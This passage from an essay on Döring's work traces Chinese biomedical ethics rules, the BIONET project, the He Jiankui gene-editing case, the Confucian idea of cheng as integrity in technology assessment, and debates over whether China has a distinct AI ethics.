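Döring judged that the regulations were a significant step but that their effect remained "at the level of political intent". The State Council, China's cabinet, gave transplant rules a firmer legal basis with its *Regulations on Human Organ Transplantation*, which took effect in May 2007. Ethics committees spread more slowly than the rules that relied on them. In a 2012 survey, *Ethics, patient rights and staff attitudes in Shanghai's psychiatric hospitals*, only 12.2% of participants said that their institution had one, although 57.56% of the city's general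 hospitals did. This finding, from one of China's richest cities, independently supports Döring's doubts about enforcement.

### BIONET and the terms of cooperation

BIONET, the EU-funded project on which Döring was a principal investigator, began because European and Chinese scientists were already working together under different rules. Its final report, *Ethical Governance of Biological and Biomedical Research* (BIONET, 2010), gives the example of a German scientist who proposes a joint project to create embryonic stem cell lines, which is illegal in Germany but legal in China.

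The project had 20 partners and brought together more than 300 scientists, doctors, lawyers, ethicists and officials. It held workshops in Beijing, Shanghai, Xi'an and Shenzhen and conferences in Changsha and London. Invited speakers described how they obtained consent, ran trials or stored samples, and the group mapped the rules and practices in each field. Partners included the sociologist Nikolas Rose and the bioethicist Qiu Renzong. Lu Guangxiu and the genome scientist Yang Huanming, whose own fields were under discussion, were also partners and could describe laboratory work at first hand. The method was less likely to expose misconduct, because nobody inspected laboratories and the findings depended on what invited participants chose to say.

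BIONET's members wanted countries to explain and synchronise their limits on manipulating human life, selecting embryos and exploiting patients and donors, but not to adopt a single worldwide code. An expert group wrote separate recommendations on best practice, and Döring edited a textbook. In 2013 Döring and ten colleagues, led by Ayo Wahlberg, drew conclusions from the project in *Social Science & Medicine*. They divided ethical governance into deliberation, regulation, oversight and interaction between researchers and participants. In joint projects, they found that it was often unclear whose regulations applied, that committees and scientists lacked the capacity for ethics review, and that dealings with research participants became harder when several nationalities were involved.

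In 2008, while the project was still running, Döring warned that European doctors did not know what they were getting involved in in China. News had emerged in 2003 that a New York team had worked with colleagues in Guangzhou on a fertility technique banned in the United States, which transfers the nucleus of one woman's egg into another's. Fetuses died in the womb at 24 and 27 weeks. Many critics accused the Americans of exploiting the difference between the two countries' rules. Döring rejected the defence that whatever China had not prohibited was legal there, and said researchers could not justify using weak regulation as a "location advantage".

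Britain's Medical Research Council also chose cooperation with precautions, and its *CURE committee report* includes a checklist for British researchers working in China. The boycotters of the 1990s worried instead that taking part would make a coercive policy look respectable. Döring answered that Chinese critics of the policy needed foreign colleagues. His argument is persuasive for the 1998 congress, where Qiu and Yang had themselves fought for an open debate, but it depends on Chinese scholars being free enough to use the support.

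That makes his 2023 praise for foreigners' freedom of research in China hard to accept without qualification. In 1997 Döring had counted basic liberties among the generally accepted conditions of any ethical debate. In 2004 he wrote that science in China was free only as long and as far as it suited the rulers. The restrictions did not ease afterwards. Fudan University in Shanghai deleted "freedom of thought" from its charter in 2019. Foreigners also faced restrictions. In March 2021 the Chinese government sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin and barred the German researcher Adrian Zenz, who studies the repression of Uyghurs, from entering the country.

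Döring may well have described his own experience accurately. A philosopher who teaches comparative culture in Changsha can have more freedom than a scholar who investigates Xinjiang. His advice that more Germans should study in China is also compatible with his 2008 warning, since people who know the country are less likely to join a bad project unknowingly. But his experience is not representative of foreign researchers in general, and even less so of their Chinese colleagues.

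### The gene-edited babies of 2018

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. The editing crossed the line that Döring had called China's Rubicon fourteen years earlier.

The reaction suggests that Chinese scientists and officials took the limit seriously. *Making sense of it all* (2021), a reflection on the case, records that China's learned societies for genetics and for stem cell research condemned the experiment, as did the National Health Commission. Rules from 2003 and 2004 already forbade it, but implanting an edited embryo was not yet a specific crime, so the court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally. China made it a specific crime in 2021. Researchers recognised a norm, ministries wrote it into weak rules, and the legislature gave it force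 only after a scandal, which fits Döring's account well.

The case also shows that a taboo can do little without supervision. Investigators in Guangdong found that He had forged his ethics approval, so a requirement for committee review had not stopped him. The bioethicist Nie Jing-Bao argued that blaming He alone ignored the responsibility of his university and other authorities. *Making sense of it all* goes further and blames a permissive climate that encouraged Chinese researchers to pursue daring "world firsts". Döring had described similar pressures in 2004, when he called the role of research "anarchic" and largely beyond the state's reach. If anything, he overestimated how far scientists' own scruples would restrain them.

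Chinese bioethicists responded with proposals including a clinical trial registry and ethics education for everyone from scientists to the general public, Scientific American reported. They also wanted to end the idea that disabled people are inferior or a burden, the prejudice behind the talk of "inferior births" in 1993. Later rules added penalties for institutions and review committees that fail to register studies or follow them up, according to the South China Morning Post. However, in *"Ethics first" reform for medical research in China*, Xu (2024) still found some policies vague and the guidance for implementing them unclear.

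## From medical ethics to the ethics of technology and AI

Rules depend on the people who apply them, so more rules alone would not have stopped He Jiankui from forging his ethics approval. In the 2010s Döring sought a remedy in integrity, which he took from Confucian ethics and proposed as a standard for assessing technology. Most of his examples still came from biomedicine.

### The move into the ethics of technology

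Döring had written about technology long before he taught in Karlsruhe. In 1998 he published an article on "Asian values" in business and technology. In 2006 he contributed a chapter on Chinese gene therapy to a book on technology assessment, which is research on a technology's likely effects, done to advise policymakers and the public.

He wrote "Globalisierung und Interkulturalität" (Globalisation and interculturality), a five-page chapter in the 2013 *Handbuch Technikethik*, a German handbook on the ethics of technology. Its editor, Armin Grunwald, heads Karlsruhe's Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS). In the summer of 2013, the institute and the philosophy department hosted the first of Döring's two seminars on good practice in technology.

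Both seminars were titled "'Good practice' as a cultural construction". Döring can use this title despite his criticism of culturalism because he separates the origin of a norm from its validity. He can accept that German and Chinese engineers learned different ideas of good practice and still ask which ideas are better justified.

His vocabulary was changing too. His 2012 habilitation thesis had "bioethics" in its title. In 2013 he published a chapter with almost the same title, but with "biotechnology" instead of "bioethics", in a book on the risks of technical progress in medicine. In a 2014 paper for technology assessors, he discussed how to assess ethics in an emerging field, using Chinese stem cell research and genetic screening as cases. "Technology" in his work therefore usually means biotechnology, and it is unclear how much of it would apply to machines or software.

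### Cheng as integrity

The Confucian term *cheng* (誠) means more than "sincerity", a common translation. In the *Great Learning*, the classic that Döring taught in Bochum, making one's intentions *cheng* means not deceiving oneself, and a noble person therefore stays watchful even when alone. In the *Doctrine of the Mean*, another short classic, *cheng* is the way of Heaven, and becoming *cheng* is the human task. Those who achieve it complete other things as well as themselves, whereas a person can be sincere without doing anyone any good.

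Döring prefers to translate *cheng* as "integrity", and in a 2015 essay he called it the "coherent whole" of integrity. *The Confucian Concept of “Cheng” (Integrity) in Relation to Publicity and Justice* (Döring 2016) treats *cheng* as a guide for judging purposes and as a rule for becoming a *junzi*, or "accomplished person". It ties everything a person thinks and does to humaneness (*ren*) and righteousness (*yi*). Its inward side is the watchfulness of the *Great Learning*, and its outward side concerns a person's role in society, where Döring looks for publicity and justice.

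Döring thinks *cheng* fits a Kantian ethics of maxims, the personal rules on which people act, if that ethics requires publicity and justice as signs that a maxim is acceptable. Kant proposed a similar test in *Perpetual Peace*, where a maxim that affects other people's rights is unjust if it cannot be made public. A scientist who could obtain human eggs only by hiding the purpose from the donors would fail this test, however sincerely he believed in the research. The test does not forbid all secrecy, since a doctor who keeps patients' records private can openly defend the rule of confidentiality.

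The link to humaneness and righteousness also keeps a sincere fanatic from counting as a person of integrity. Its drawback is that people disagree about what is humane. Sheng Huizhen and Lu Guangxiu, who disagreed about the moral status of the early embryo, could both have acted with complete integrity, so appealing to *cheng* can't settle their dispute.

### Integrity as an indicator

Döring applied the idea to technology assessment at a conference in Berlin in February 2015, the final event of an EU project on parliaments and civil society. His paper *Integrity as an Indicator in Technology Assessment* appears in the conference proceedings, which ITAS announced in *PACITA conference proceedings published* (2016).

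An indicator is a tool for learning about one selected aspect of the world, and the choice of aspect affects what people do about a problem. Boavida and Böschen give the example of chemicals in *Indicators in Technology Assessment*. Regulators used to look mainly at indicators of damage, such as toxicity. From the 2000s they also considered indicators of hazard, such as persistence in the environment, which support precaution before anyone has proved harm.

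Döring objects to reliance on "quantitative or formalistic indicators" and wants qualitative ones to count for more. According to Boavida and Böschen, who organised the panel at which he spoke, an indicator of integrity would identify secondary interests that have entered science. His examples are ideology, administration, commerce and utility. He presumably includes utility, which many people use to judge a technology, because he thinks usefulness should result from good science rather than direct it.

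The scheme applies to organisations as well as individuals. Döring describes it as a professional programme of self-cultivation under "adherence-based governance". Doctors distinguish a patient who complies with instructions from one who adheres to a treatment because he has agreed to it. Döring probably had this distinction in mind, since the University of Kent listed "Integrity and Adherence in Science and Medicine" among his research topics. On this reading, a laboratory needs staff who want to do good work and rules they have reason to accept.

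He also sets conditions for the assessment. People from different disciplines should discuss the problem openly, without fixing the outcome in advance. They should define quality early, choose indicators for a definite purpose, and combine judgements of quality with measurement. They should also examine science as a process, so a good result would not excuse a bad way of reaching it.

The paper draws on Döring's continuing study of how Europe and China govern quality and ethics in biotechnology and health research. One of his older cases, in which Shanghai scientists certified their work under the city's own stem cell guidelines, illustrates what the indicator might add. A formal indicator would record that the certificate existed, while an assessor looking for integrity would also ask whether the guidelines protected egg donors or mainly helped the scientists publish in foreign journals.

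### Can integrity be measured?

Boavida and Böschen offer a way to test the proposal. They distinguish an indicator from its criteria, which are the values and interests people use to judge it, and from its observables, which are the empirical methods that make it concrete. If the indicator is a chemical's persistence, for example, an observable could be a laboratory test of how long the chemical takes to break down.

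The criteria for integrity could be publicity and justice, but observable signs of it are much harder to find. Boavida and Böschen's summary of Döring's proposal lists procedures but no tests. An assessor might compare a trial's registered plan with its published results, trace its funding, or check whether an ethics committee has ever rejected a project. These checks are better at detecting failures of integrity than at confirming it. A committee that has never rejected a project may be weak, or researchers may bring it only sound projects.

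The Confucian source of the idea makes measurement even harder. Much of *cheng* lies in how people behave when nobody is watching, and an assessor who watches them changes that condition. People who know which signs count can also produce them.

Comparing countries is also difficult because it requires data that exist in every country under study. At the Berlin panel, Rainer Frietsch discussed how to measure society's impact on innovation for such comparisons. An integrity indicator for Germany and China would need such data too, and research could look cleaner than it is where journalists and courts expose fewer conflicts of interest.

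Döring's distrust of numbers nevertheless has good support. Boavida and Böschen cite the economist Christopher Freeman, who found that research spending and patents could not explain Japan's industrial success in the 1970s and 1980s. These measures did not show how Japanese firms developed better products more quickly. The Soviet Union's heavy spending on research did not guarantee innovation either. Such cases show that figures can mislead, but not that a judgement of integrity would be more accurate.

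It also matters who makes that judgement. If ideology counts as a secondary interest, an official could use the indicator against a critic of the government as easily as an assessor could use it against political interference. Döring's demand for open discussion is the main protection against this, but it is weakest where open discussion is risky. Integrity therefore works better as a set of questions for an inquiry than as a score.

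### The dispute over a distinct Chinese AI ethics

Döring does not appear to have published anything in German or English devoted to AI or digital technology. In 2022 he took part in a symposium on China's global influence, which led to the Theresianische Militärakademie's book *Die Rückkehr des Drachen* (2023), but none of the book's chapter titles mentions either subject.

Other scholars have also written about Confucianism and technology. Wong (2011) sought a Confucian ethics of technology in *Dao, Harmony and Personhood* because non-Western traditions hardly figured in the field. Di Toro (2026) makes a similar case for AI in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*. She finds that Chinese authors on AI ethics often cite Western philosophy, while European and North American authors show little interest in Confucianism or Buddhism.

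The main Confucian proposal is to base AI ethics on harmony. Di Toro follows the philosopher Li Chenyang, who sees harmony as a continuing effort to reconcile differences rather than as agreement. In the *Analects*, the noble person "is in harmony but does not conform". Song Bing concludes that a global AI ethics should restrain people's urge to dismiss values unlike their own. Liu JeeLoo argues that a Confucian approach could preserve human ethical diversity in robots, and that programmers could create environments in which machines learn to act permissibly.

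Di Toro connects this training with another line of the *Analects*, "The noble man is not a tool", and concludes that AI also needs moral instruction. This inference is doubtful because Confucius was speaking of people, and a reader could equally conclude that a machine, being a tool, cannot become a noble person.

Di Toro also finds Confucian ideas in official documents. A Chinese government committee's 2021 ethical norms call for "human–computer harmony and friendliness" and for self-reflection by those who work on AI. She contrasts the call for "people-centered" AI in a 2022 Chinese position paper with the "moral status of primacy" that the European Commission's 2019 guidelines give human beings. But the 2021 norms also make humans ultimately responsible for AI, so the absence of such a phrase from the position paper is weak evidence of a different philosophy.

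The same documents support the view that the principles are largely shared. The 2021 norms require fairness, privacy, security, human control and accountability. A 2019 Chinese report had already called for transparent algorithms that respect human rights. In 2022 a state research academy praised UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics as the broadest agreement governments had reached, and a Chinese expert had been a member of the 24-person group that drafted it. *A community-of-practice approach to understanding Chinese policymaking on AI ethics* takes the middle position that principles such as privacy and fairness resemble Western ones but have different connotations in Chinese culture.

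Sceptics doubt that the principles change much in practice. In *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, the Berlin institute MERICS, which China sanctioned in 2021, found a "large gap" between broad principles and the standards, laws and corporate rules needed to apply them. It also found that local governments, companies, academics and the public shape policy along with Beijing. It is hard to find a single "Chinese" ethics in such a process.

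Since then China has written more of its principles into rules. Its trial measures for ethics review in science and technology, in force since December 2023, cover both medicine and AI. Organisations in either field must set up an ethics committee if their research involves sensitive ethical questions. Outside experts must also carry out a second review of some projects, including work on algorithms that can sway public opinion and on highly autonomous systems that make decisions affecting safety or health. In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft ethics rules for AI. These measures narrow the gap that MERICS described, but they regulate research and development and do little to show whether privacy or fairness limits the state's own use of AI.

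Döring's writing on bioethics bears on this dispute, though these connections are inferences he has not drawn himself. His argument about tradition implies that harmony needs a justification beyond its Confucian origin. It also counts against the 2022 position paper's call for governments to build ethical systems "suited to their national conditions", if those conditions are meant to justify the norms.

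His method would also mean considering politics before philosophy when explaining the official language. Di Toro notes that President Hu Jintao promoted a "harmonious society" in 2004, so the officials who wrote of "human–computer harmony" may have been following a party slogan as much as the *Analects*. Finally, his work on biomedicine gives reason to look beyond the text of the 2023 measures, because they rely on committees inside the organisations that do the research, and He Jiankui forged an approval from such a committee.
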